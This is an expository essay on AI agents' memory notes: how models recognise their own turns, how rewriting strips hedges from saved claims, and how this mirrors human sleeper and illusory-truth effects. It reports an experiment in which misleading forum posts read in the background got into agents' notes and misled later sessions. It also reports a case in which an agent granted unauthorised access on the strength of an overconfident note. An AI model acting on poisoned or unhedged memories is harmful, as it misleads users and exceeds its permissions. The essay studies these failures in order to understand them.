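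$R$ is close to 1 when the model's own version of a message is about as different from the user and system versions as those are from each other, and small when the user and system versions are close together and the model's own is far from both. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, $R$ was already 0.26 after the first layer. Thirteen of the 25 models met the team's criterion for representing their own messages as distinct, which required a consistent difference in at least 80 percent of the texts tested.

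The team also asked each model who had written the message, with "you", the user and the system as the options. Seven models recognised their own messages, meaning that they answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B gave this answer with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. All seven were among the 13 models with a distinct representation. If the representation and the recognition were unrelated, the probability of this would be

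$\binom{13}{7} \Big/ \binom{25}{7} \approx 0.004$

The other six models with the representation did not recognise their own messages, and the remaining 12 had neither.

To test whether the representation causes the recognition, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models that recognised their own messages. In each layer, they found the eight directions along which a model's own message differed most from the same text in a user turn. They then replaced the values along only those directions with the values from the user version. After the edit, the models answered "you" for their own messages at most 7 percent of the time.

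The reverse edit gave a user's message the values found in the model's own messages, and the models then claimed more of the user's messages as their own. This effect varied widely, and in some models it was small when the team edited eight directions per layer but larger when they edited 64. Changing eight random directions had much less effect than removing the representation. The edits did not damage the models' reading or arithmetic in general, since all six models still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two numbers correctly at least 93 percent of the time.

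The team used a guessing game to test whether the representation matters when nobody asks about authorship. One player thinks of a secret number and the other guesses it. A message in the conversation said that its writer would choose the number. If the message was in the model's own turn, the model should say "Go ahead", and if it was in the user's turn, the model should guess. Editing the representation changed which role the models played, always in the predicted direction. The team had decided beforehand to analyse only games that a model could play properly without edits, which excluded two of the six models.

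These experiments give good evidence that some models use an internal label for their own turns, but the label can depend on small formatting details. The chat template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty space for reasoning to the model's earlier messages. When the team left out this space, the probability that the model would claim a message it had written fell from 0.79 to 0.10, unless the model could reason before answering.

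Whether a model has the label also has little to do with its general ability. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B lack the label despite having the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B, and across the models, recognition was unrelated to scores on a test of graduate-level science. Li and colleagues suspect that models acquire the label when developers train them to act as agents, because an agent has to distinguish its own actions from everything else it reads. They have not yet tested this by comparing models before and after such training.

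### Notes without the original marker

A turn marker shows who delivered a text in the current conversation, which is not always who wrote it. When the agent in the server example wrote "Server runs version 4.2", the line was part of its own turn. When the agent opens the file a week later, the program typically returns the contents as a tool result, labeled "tool". That label correctly shows that a tool opened the file, but it doesn't identify the writer, and the original marker stayed in the old transcript. Li and colleagues did not test tool results, but their findings suggest that even a model with an internal label for its own turns would not apply it to such a note. The model has to infer from the wording who wrote the note.

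Language models may be able to judge who wrote a text, to some extent. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured how uncertain each model was about the next token. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model they examined most closely, this held even when the text was marked as a user's turn or not marked. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in the version of Llama without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

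But a model that reads its own text with more certainty can't necessarily identify that text as its own. G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B whether somebody else had supplied the beginning of its answer, and found that it used a different mechanism to decide. The model compared the answer's topic with the one it had been about to choose, which it had represented while reading the user's request. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's verdict changed, even though the answer was the same. An agent that opens an old note in a new session usually has no such representation to compare the note with, because the request that led to the note is no longer in the context window.

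The models in these experiments were much less capable than the leading ones. G. and Lindsey also did not test conversations that mix a model's own words with files and tool results, as an agent's sessions do. Their texts were full answers to questions, and a four-word note, such as the one about the server, has far less style to recognise.

Even if the agent recognises the note as its own, the note won't show whether version 4.2 was a guess, because the agent would have written the same four words if it had read the number off the server.

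## How statements become separated from their source

An agent's note can record the number 4.2 without recording that it was a guess. People can also remember a statement while no longer connecting it with their reason for doubting it, though this usually takes days or weeks. This is the usual explanation of the sleeper effect, in which a message that people discount at first becomes more influential over time.

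*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces the effect to a study of American soldiers who watched an army propaganda film during the Second World War. The film had changed their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Carl Hovland, one of the psychologists who ran the study, suspected that the soldiers remembered the message but forgot its source.

### Trusted and distrusted sources

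*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) tested this idea by giving Yale students the same articles attributed to different sources. Each student read four short articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, with the supposed source named at the end of each. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 percent did. Students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later, and 61 of them attended all three sessions.

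The table gives net changes of opinion, meaning the share of cases in which students moved towards an article's position minus the share in which they moved away from it. The four-week figure is the sum of the two changes that Hovland and Weiss report.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net change immediately after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Further change over four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |
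| Net change after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Facts right immediately after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Facts right after four weeks | 64.5% | 66.7% |

Students learned the facts about equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, but distrust kept them from accepting the articles' conclusions. Hovland and Weiss argue that this resistance faded faster than the memory of the content.

Among students who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source, 93 percent could name it immediately after reading and 55 percent still could four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss therefore dropped the requirement that people forget the source. A student may still know that *Pravda* published the article, but thinking about submarines no longer brings *Pravda* to mind. Psychologists call this dissociation, meaning that the reason for discounting a message becomes less accessible in memory (Albarracín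 et al., 2017). *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* uses the same account to explain why someone who saw a fake news article with a "disputed" tag might believe it later, when a friend sends it without the tag.

Every group in the experiment read articles, so the results can't show how much opinions would have changed without them. The article about the future of cinemas was also an exception to the pattern, because it lost influence whichever source was named.

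### When the sleeper effect occurs

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. They measured each change in agreement in standard deviations:

$d = \dfrac{M_{\text{later}} - M_{\text{first}}}{SD}$

Here $M_{\text{first}}$ is the average agreement soon after the message, $M_{\text{later}}$ is the average at a later test, and $SD$ is the spread of people's answers. When people had a reason to doubt the message, agreement rose by an average of 0.08, the same amount as among people who had received no message. Among people who had a reason to trust the message, agreement fell by 0.21.

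Kumkale and Albarracín call this average result a relative sleeper effect, because agreement with doubted messages held up better over time than agreement with trusted ones but rose no more than opinions drifted on their own. An absolute sleeper effect requires a rise beyond that drift. It appeared when people learned the reason for doubt after the message and were able and motivated to think about what they had read, because they had seen the message more than once, knew the subject well or had something at stake. Agreement then rose by about 0.25, enough to move an average person to where someone at the 60th percentile had started. There was no reliable rise when the reason for doubt came first.

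The best-known version of the effect, in which the message comes from a distrusted source, has the weakest support. Agreement rose by 0.22 when the reason for doubt was a disclaimer, such as a statement that the message was false, but by only 0.02 when it was a distrusted source. Disclaimers always came after the message, which accounts for part of the difference. Even when experimenters named the distrusted source after the message, the rise was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

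The evidence on memory is thin but fits the theory. In the 11 data sets that recorded whether people could recall the reason for doubt, agreement rose more where fewer people could. Kumkale and Albarracín can't tell whether those who couldn't recall it had forgotten it or just failed to retrieve it. If they failed to retrieve it, a reminder should undo the rise in agreement. In an experiment that Kelman and Hovland published in 1953, agreement fell by 0.21 when they reminded people of the source just before the later test and rose by 0.11 when they didn't. Neither change was clearly different from zero.

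### Losing the doubt while saving a note

An agent can lose its reason for doubt as soon as it saves a note. Suppose the agent in the server example had been more careful and recorded its guess as a guess. The table shows how this invented note changes over three rewrites. Each time, the model sees only the previous version and tries to shorten it.

| Stage | Text of the note | What a later session can work out |
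|---|---|---|
| First note | "Server probably runs 4.2, going by the manual's examples. Not checked." | It was a guess, with a weak basis, and nobody checked it |
| First rewrite | "Server probably runs 4.2 (manual)." | The number is uncertain and has something to do with a manual |
| Second rewrite | "Server runs 4.2 (manual)." | A manual appears to document the server's version |
| Third rewrite | "Server runs 4.2." | Nothing about where the number came from |

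Every rewrite keeps the number, and each would pass as a reasonable summary of the version before it. The second is arguably the most misleading because it still names a source, the manual, which contained nothing about this server.

Losses like these add up because a model that works only from the latest note can't detect that a "probably" is missing, so it can't put the word back. If each rewrite has a 90 percent chance of keeping a qualification that is still in the note, the chance that the qualification survives $n$ rewrites is $0.9^n$, which is 73 percent after three and 35 percent after ten. The number itself is more likely to survive because the note would be useless for choosing an update without it, while the note still looks complete when "probably" is dropped.

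Rewriting removes the doubt, regardless of how much time passes. An agent could run all three rewrites within a minute and lose it, but if the agent stopped after the first note, that note would still contain the doubt years later.

Designers of agents have often assumed that rewriting notes is harmless. Zhang and colleagues, whose agents could no longer solve puzzles they had already solved, list four published systems built on this assumption, all of which update their notes after every interaction. The researchers accept that an agent can't keep everything, because raw records grow without limit and are hard to apply to new problems.

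### Measurements of lost qualifications

Models drop qualifications even from carefully written texts. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the study supported, which can arise when a summary omits details that limit a result's scope. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Most of the ten models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

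An agent's notes can lose meaning when a verb changes form. "I am working at Corvida" hints that the job may be temporary, but the note "The user works at Corvida" loses that hint. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave models pairs of statements that differed only in this way. In 210 of 381 pairs, the models turned "is working" into "works" while leaving the matching "works" statement alone, and the opposite never happened. The team found the same one-way loss in all 11 models it tested and in three systems that manage agents' notes.

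A developer can instruct the model to keep such qualifications. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for the saving step, includes a prompt in the style of the memory library LangMem that tells the model to add a caveat to anything uncertain, reported or hypothetical rather than record it as an unqualified fact. The same prompt asks for at most 16 concise declarative statements, each classed as a fact, a preference, an intention, a rule or "other". A guess about a server fits none of the first four classes, so a model following the prompt may class it as a fact. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tested remarks about fictional colleagues and attributes the preservation of doubt to explicit wording rather than length.

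### How later sessions read the notes

A missing qualification does harm only if it changes what a later reader does, and the results on this are mixed. Panthi and colleagues gave notes to other models and recorded whether the models acted without first asking the user. GLM-5.2 acted without asking for 64 percent of the notes that used "works" and 40 percent of those that used "is working." Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference, some models showed none, and one acted without asking more often when the notes used "is working."

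Larger changes in wording may matter more. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes a case in which the saving step turned a casual, hedged remark into a confident assertion with a date, and the agent then gave someone unauthorised access. The paper concludes that the agent responded to the confident wording, not to the source of the remark.

Experiments on outdated notes had similar results, although they used small models. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four note features, comparing the eight combinations with each feature to the eight without it. Removing the label from an outdated note made models of every size rely too much on the note. Making its source look more official had little effect. Giving the outdated note a newer date was the most harmful change for the largest models tested.

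Dates may be a particular risk because good models' answers depend heavily on them. In one experiment in *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), the time of an event changed GPT-6 Sol's answers by 99.8 percentage points, while the order in which it read the evidence made almost no difference. A guess with a recent date could therefore override an older observation, even in a system with no rule that favours the latest value.

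An agent may give a note the wrong weight even when the note names its source. *What Counts as Evidence?* also reports that some models identified the more reliable of two sources but were barely influenced by its reliability, while others that identified it about as well were influenced much more. Similarly, Hovland and Weiss's students could often name a source that no longer affected their opinion. The causes probably differ, because the students had stopped connecting the source with the topic over several weeks, while the models had all the evidence in front of them.

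### Claims from background reading

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the puzzle study, traces claims from an agent's reading into its notes and then into a later session. The team used OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. An OpenClaw agent checks sources such as email and news feeds on a schedule. In the version the team tested, this background reading went into the same session as the user's conversation, though the user would normally see none of it.

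The team ran agents with five personas, all on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent read a post on a private copy of a forum for AI agents. The posts contained misleading claims about software versions, financial products or academic papers. The agent then did unrelated work, and in most conditions the user asked it to save notes, without mentioning the forum. Afterwards the team started a new session and gave the agent a task where the claim could mislead it. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs for each kind of request.

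| Request to save | Claim saved in notes | Claim shaped the later session | Same, with web search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| Instruction to review the session and save useful findings to a named file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

The zeros in the first row show that the later effect depended on the notes. When the request was most explicit, the claim affected the later session in about five of every six runs in which the agent had saved it. Web search helped only partly, and an agent could choose not to use it.

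The rates were much lower when the agents browsed a feed in which only one of 20 posts was misleading. With the most explicit request, they saved the claim in 28.9 percent of runs, and it shaped the later session in 17.8 percent. These figures are probably closer to ordinary use, though a real agent reads many feeds over many days.

A sceptical persona made agents much less likely to act on the claims. When the team tested agents immediately after they read the posts, the sceptical agent acted on the claims in 16.7 percent of runs and the boldest agent in 61.1 percent. The comparison doesn't cover later sessions, so it doesn't show whether a sceptical agent also keeps the claims out of its notes or whether its doubts are preserved there.

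One comparison in these data looks like a sleeper effect. Averaged over the five personas, agents without web search acted on the claims in about 47 percent of runs right after reading them, but in 76 percent of runs when they started a new session after the most explicit request to save. A claim may well seem more trustworthy in a file of useful findings than in a forum post. But the increase appeared only with that request, and agents may have saved mainly the claims they already believed. The save rate also counts any note that contained the claim, so it doesn't show how many notes still named the forum.

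The study tested one small model and a version of OpenClaw from January 2026. Developers have since proposed a change that removes some background activity from the session's transcript, but Zhang and colleagues point out that text the agent reads in the background can still share a context with the user's conversation.

### False claims that persist without endorsement

Rewriting doesn't always make a claim sound more certain. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated small communities in which models wrote short articles for a general audience from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate material. The study used four models and 12 facts, such as the location of a NASA briefing. After two rounds, Liu split each community into two branches. In one, the writers received the previous round's articles along with new material. In the other, outside texts of matching length replaced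 those articles.

Liu scored the presence of a false claim separately from an article's attitude to it. Let $P$ be 1 if an article contains the complete false claim and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be 1 if the article explicitly rejects the claim. Then

$U = P(1 - R)$

is 1 when the article passes on the claim without rejecting it. An article can do this without endorsing the claim, for instance by attributing it to other people.

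By the fifth round, returning the articles had raised the number that contained the complete false claim from 85 to 92 of 96, an increase of 7.29 percentage points (95 percent interval, 2.08 to 13.54). Explicit endorsement fell from 22 to 14 articles, or 8.33 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 22.92 points to a rise of 6.25, so endorsement may not have fallen. $U$ rose by 4.17 points, which is also compatible with no change.

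The average combines very different results from individual models. Kimi-K2.6 wrote six of the seven additional articles that contained a false claim. DeepSeek's model endorsed false claims more often when its articles came back to it, while the other three did so less often. False claims were common in both branches because the regular material contained three inaccurate items for every accurate one.

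The NASA briefing took place in Washington, but the false version put it in Houston. In the branch with returned articles, all eight final-round articles mentioned Houston without endorsing or rejecting it. In the other branch, six did the same and two endorsed it. The writers had turned an assertion into a report of what others believed, but they still passed the name of the wrong city to the next writer.

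This is nearly the opposite of what happened to the hedged remark in *Manufactured Confidence*. The difference may be that Liu's writers saw conflicting accounts in every round and had about 200 words to describe the disagreement, while a model that condenses notes often has one version of a statement and one line to record it. An agent whose notes contained both 3.9 and 4.2 might therefore record that they disagree, unless its instructions required it to keep only the latest value.

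Liu also tried removing only the false details from earlier articles. In one article, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". A model that read the edited article still wrote that most posts put the briefing in Houston, because the city's name appeared elsewhere in its context. In a second set of trials across the 12 facts, 36 of 48 articles included a false claim without rejecting it, whether or not Liu had edited the earlier text. Deleting "4.2" from one of an agent's notes could fail in the same way if the number remains in another note.

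## Why people believe repeated statements more

The students in Hovland and Weiss's study read each article once, but outside the laboratory, people encounter many claims repeatedly. Through the illusory truth effect, this repetition can make a claim more convincing even though it adds no new evidence.

### The first experiment

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave college students 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. Few students would have known the answers. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest marsupial. The students rated a second list two weeks later and a third two weeks after that. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists,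 and the rest of each list was new.

On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of statements that were not repeated did not change. Repetition raised ratings of both true and false statements.

Most later experiments use a different design, described in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021). People first read or hear a set of statements, usually trivia. Then they judge the truth of a second set, about half of it repeated from the first and half new. The effect is the difference between their average ratings of the repeated and new statements. People don't have to judge truth the first time they encounter a statement, because that isn't part of the first task. Doing so makes the effect much smaller.

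### Size of the effect

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. (This is not the Ye who studied role confusion in language models.) They measured the effect with Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, like the $d$ in the meta-analysis of the sleeper effect:

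$g = J \times \dfrac{M_{\text{repeated}} - M_{\text{new}}}{SD}$

The two $M$s are the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements, and $J$, a number slightly below 1, corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate such differences. The overall result was $g$ = 0.37, with a 95 percent interval from 0.30 to 0.44. That is about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.67, and it would raise an average rating to roughly the 64th percentile of ratings for new statements.

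The figure of 0.37 includes a correction for small studies that report unusually large effects. Ye and colleagues found many such studies and few small ones with weak or negative results, which suggests that some disappointing results never reached print. Their correction fits a line through the results:

$g_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 SE_i^2 + \text{error}$

Here $g_i$ is one result and $SE_i$ is its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. The intercept $\beta_0$ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. Ye and colleagues warn that this method is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do.

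Poor reporting adds further uncertainty. Of the 366 results in the analysis, 136 lacked a standard deviation and 282 lacked the correlation between people's ratings of repeated and new statements. The team filled the gaps with typical values from other studies, and using more extreme values moved the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.44. Henderson and colleagues had also planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because they thought filling such gaps required overly strong assumptions.

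The Truth Effect Database (TED) avoids this problem by collecting the individual answers from 56 studies. Its estimate of 0.70 is much larger, but it does not correct for publication bias and covers only studies whose researchers shared their data. The narrow interval around 0.37 therefore understates the uncertainty about the average size of the effect, though none of these estimates is close to zero.

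The database also shows that the effect of repetition varies between people. On rating scales, repetition raised truth ratings by an average of 8 percent of the scale's maximum, with a standard deviation of 10 percent between people. If the effects follow a normal curve, about one person in five tends to rate repeated statements as less true than new ones.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

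The table shows the average effect in each group of studies that Ye and colleagues compared. These averages aren't adjusted for other differences between the groups. The last column gives the result of a separate analysis that held the other features constant.

| Feature of the study | Average effect ($g$) | Reliable difference with other features held constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Task at first reading | Judging truth 0.10; unrelated task 0.42; only reading or listening 0.47 | Yes, smaller when people judged truth |
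| Cue about a statement's truth at first reading | "False" −0.18; no cue 0.43; "true" 0.70 | Yes for "false"; uncertain for "true" compared with no cue |
| Material | Trivia and similar statements 0.41; news headlines 0.17; opinions and marketing claims 0.47 | Yes, smaller for headlines than for trivia |
| Time per statement at first reading | Up to 5 seconds 0.39; longer 0.48; own pace 0.34 | Uncertain, possibly larger above 5 seconds |
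| Delay before the test | None 0.46; up to a day 0.33; two days to a week 0.36; longer 0.25 | Only between up to a day and two days to a week |
| General warning before first reading | Warned 0.34; not warned 0.44 | No |
| General warning before the test | Warned 0.38; not warned 0.37 | No |
| Wording of the repetition | Identical 0.36; paraphrased 0.63 | No |
| Form | Written 0.38; spoken 0.30; both 0.32 | No |
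| Time per statement at the test | Up to 5 seconds 0.42; longer 0.27; own pace 0.37 | No |
| Actual truth | True 0.46; false 0.33; unverifiable 0.31 | No |
| Share of true statements in the study | Almost no change as the share rises | No |
| Who saw the repeated and new statements | Same people 0.38; separate groups 0.17 | No, but only five results used separate groups |
| Answer format | True or false 0.43; rating scale 0.36; 100-point slider 0.23 | No |
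| Midpoint on the scale | With 0.30; without 0.40 | No |
| Setting | Online 0.40; in person 0.31 | No |

Together, these features account for about 37 percent of the variation between studies, so much of it remains unexplained.

When people judged whether a statement was true at first reading, the effect of repetition fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Having to judge a statement may bring relevant knowledge to mind, so that people rely less on how familiar the statement feels later. But people may also remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would shrink the measured effect without making them better at recognising falsehoods. Earlier experiments that Ye and colleagues cite found that the reduction disappeared after about two days.

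When cues indicated that a particular repeated statement was false, people on average rated it as slightly less true than new statements. This reversal of the usual repetition effect comes from a simple group average, but with other features held constant, such cues still lowered the effect by 0.66 compared with no cue.

The kind of cue seems to matter, although each kind appeared in only two to 16 results. Telling people that a statement was false lowered the effect by 1.12 when they were told some time after reading it, and by 0.91 when they were told immediately. Information that the source was unreliable lowered it by 0.73, and doubtful wording such as "it is unlikely that" lowered it by 0.57. Labels attached to statements made no reliable difference, though one study in the review found that the label "false" worked while "disputed by a third-party fact-checker" had little impact. Knowing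 that a source is unreliable may help only if people remember it when they judge the statement, which the research on the sleeper effect would also suggest.

A general warning that some statements are false had no reliable effect, whether people received it before they first read the statements or before the test. The evidence is weak, because the researchers could not tell whether people had received an early warning in 162 of the 366 results, or whether they had received a late one in 259. They also counted cues about particular statements as warnings. An earlier experiment by Jalbert and colleagues did find that an early warning helped, but people who know only that some statements are false still don't know which ones to doubt.

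Repetition may increase belief in headlines less than in trivia because headlines are less ambiguous. Researchers usually choose trivia that few people know, but they often choose headlines to study misinformation on social media. Readers may also be more cautious on social media.

### Number of repetitions

The meta-analysis covers only statements that people had encountered once before the test. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports experiments in which people saw statements up to 27 times. In the first, 51 people saw 50 trivia statements between one and nine times each, in random order, and rated how interesting each one was every time it appeared. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The second experiment used fewer statements and more repetitions, with 57 people aged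 35 or younger. The table gives the average truth ratings.

| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

Half or more of the total increase came from a single earlier exposure. Hassan and Barber describe the pattern as logarithmic, so that after $n$ exposures the rating is

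$T(n) = a + b \ln(n + 1)$

where $a$ is the rating of a new statement and $b$ sets how steeply ratings rise. On this curve, the first exposure adds as much as the tenth to nineteenth exposures do together, because both double $n + 1$. The curve fitted people's ratings better than a straight line, with an average correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.47 in the second experiment.

A logarithm may not be the best curve, though, because it keeps rising, whereas the ratings showed no reliable increase after nine exposures. Hassan and Barber acknowledge that the ratings seem to approach a ceiling, but they didn't test a curve that has one. They also used only true statements, to avoid leaving anyone with false beliefs. Many people dropped out, and of the 153 who agreed to take part in the first experiment, 51 remained in the analysis.

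Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition tended to increase belief in the claim, but it also made the speaker seem less trustworthy and more intent on persuading, which tended to lower belief.

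### Delay

Meta-analyses are a poor way to study how long the effect lasts, because studies with long delays often differ from others in their tasks and materials. In the 2026 analysis, the effect was 0.20 smaller when the test came within a day than when it came two to seven days later, with other features held constant. A 2010 meta-analysis found no relationship between delay and the size of the effect.

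Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found that the effect of repetition on belief shrank over a month. The analysis included 567 British adults, who began by sorting 64 trivia statements into topics such as sport and geography. They then rated the truth of 16 of these statements and 16 new ones, and did so again with different statements after a day, a week and a month. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements scored higher than new ones by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements hardly changed, so the gap shrank because ratings of repeated statements fell.

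This is good evidence that a single exposure loses most of its influence within a month, at least for trivia that people sorted by topic. Smaller experiments have had conflicting results. One found no effect after ten minutes but a clear effect after a week, and another found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. The first task may explain part of the conflict, since some experiments had people judge whether the statements were true when they first read them.

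The decline is also evidence against the explanation that people believe repeated statements because they forget that they read them in the experiment and credit them to a more credible source. If that were the cause, the effect should have grown as people forgot, as the sleeper effect does.

### Whether knowledge protects people

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh found that repeating a false statement, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear, raised its truth ratings even among people who knew the correct answer. They established what people knew both from published norms and by testing the participants themselves. Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects only people who don't know the answer.

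Fazio and colleagues then asked whether people use their knowledge first or the ease with which they read the statement, known as processing fluency. The difference is clearest for a false statement. Let $K$ be the probability that a person retrieves the correct answer, $F$ the probability that they call the statement true because it was easy to read, and $G$ the probability that they guess "true" if they use neither. If people use knowledge first, they call the statement true with probability

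$P = (1 - K)\,[F + (1 - F)\,G]$

If fluency comes first, the probability is

$P = F + (1 - F)(1 - K)\,G$

With invented values of 0.8 for $K$, 0.3 for $F$ and 0.5 for $G$, people accept the false statement 13 percent of the time if knowledge comes first and 37 percent if fluency does. If fluency comes first, even perfect knowledge ($K$ = 1) would not prevent errors. Fazio and colleagues concluded from their modelling that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge, and they call this reliance knowledge neglect.

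How knowledge affects the illusory truth effect is an open question again. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (published online in December 2025) re-examines both the original finding and the model in which fluency dominates. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, from Vanderbilt University, supports the original finding. Participants rated repeated claims as more accurate than new ones, and a cue meant to motivate them made no difference, even when they had relevant knowledge.

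Absurd statements are a harder test, because nearly everyone can tell that they are false. In one experiment, people rated the truth of claims such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" on a 100-point scale, after seeing some of them five times. Repetition increased the average rating. But the psychologist David Myers, in *The Crazy Power of Repetition*, points out that people differed widely in this work by Doris Lacassagne. Barely more than half of the 232 participants moved towards believing repeated untruths, and the rest did not change or became more sceptical.

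The dispute is partly about what it means for knowledge to "protect" someone. If repetition raises the truth rating of a claim about elephants from 3 to 8 on a 100-point scale, knowledge has still kept the person from believing the claim, even though repetition had an effect. Small increases matter more near the middle of the scale, where they can turn doubt into acceptance. Most trivia in these experiments falls there, and so would a claim about an unfamiliar version number.

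### Ease of reading and links in memory

Most psychologists attribute the effect to processing fluency. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth. They may have learned to do so because true statements are often easier to process than false ones. Experiments without repetition support this explanation, since people rated statements as truer when the font was easier to read or the speaker easier to understand. Researchers have also reversed the effect by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood.

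In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used response times to find out which part of the judgment process repetition affects. In their model, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold for answering "true" or "false". The researchers used the model to estimate how fast the evidence builds up, whether people start closer to one answer, and how long they spend on other steps such as reading.

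In an experiment with 75 people, repetition made people start closer to "true", gather evidence faster and spend less time on the other steps. These effects were weaker after a week than after ten minutes. A second experiment, with 81 people, separated reading a question from judging a one-word answer to it. People read repeated questions faster and still leaned towards "true", but they did not gather evidence faster once the answer appeared. Stump and colleagues suspect that they had begun gathering it while reading the question. The lean towards "true" resembles a finding by Jacoby and colleagues that students were more willing to call a name famous if they had read it earlier.

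Henderson and colleagues found that repetition increased belief most when the test followed immediately. This result is hard to explain by fluency, because people are most likely to notice a repetition in an immediate test. When they can see why a statement feels easy, they should discount the feeling, just as Jacoby's attentive students ruled out names they remembered reading.

Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed the referential theory, in which people judge a statement by how the things it refers to are linked in memory. People already link some things, such as students and teachers, but not others, such as sailors and secretaries. Reading "The zipper was invented in Norway" links zippers to Norway. When people read the sentence again, the link is already there, so the statement seems coherent and therefore true. The two explanations are compatible, because stronger links would also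 make a statement easier to process.

The two explanations differ over what happens when a statement repeats earlier words but changes their meaning. If familiar words were enough to increase belief, people should also be more likely to believe a statement that contradicts an earlier one in similar words. Udry and Barber argue that they aren't, because the links have to agree in meaning. Under either explanation, paraphrases should increase belief. In the meta-analysis, their effect was at least as large as that of exact repetition, though only 16 results involved paraphrases.

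The diminishing gains from repetition fit more than one explanation. Hassan and Barber predicted them from research showing that brain cells respond less to a repeated stimulus, with a smaller drop each time. But links in memory could also strengthen by a smaller amount with each repetition.

### Repetition as evidence

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that believing repeated statements more is often reasonable. In its formal model, doing so makes beliefs more accurate when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. Fluency could still be the mechanism, and this account would then explain why people came to trust fluency.

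Bayes' rule shows when repetition is good evidence. Let $H$ mean that a statement is true and $R$ that a source reports it. Then

$\dfrac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \dfrac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \dfrac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$

The left side is the odds after the report that the statement is true. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the report, and the second is how many times more likely the report is if the statement is true than if it is false.

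Suppose the odds that the statement is true are even at first, and the source is right 80 percent of the time. The source reports the statement with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the report multiplies the odds by 4. The odds are then 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent.

Now suppose that three such sources report the statement independently, meaning that one source's mistake does not make another's more likely. Each report multiplies the odds by 4:

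$1 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$

The probability is now 64/65, or about 98.5 percent. Three people who each read the version number off the server would be sources of this kind.

If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the calculation changes. Once the first report exists, the copies will repeat it whether it is true or false, so each has a probability of 1 in both cases and multiplies the odds by 1:

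$1 \times 4 \times 1 \times 1 = 4$

The probability stays at 80 percent, and a thousand copies would not change it.

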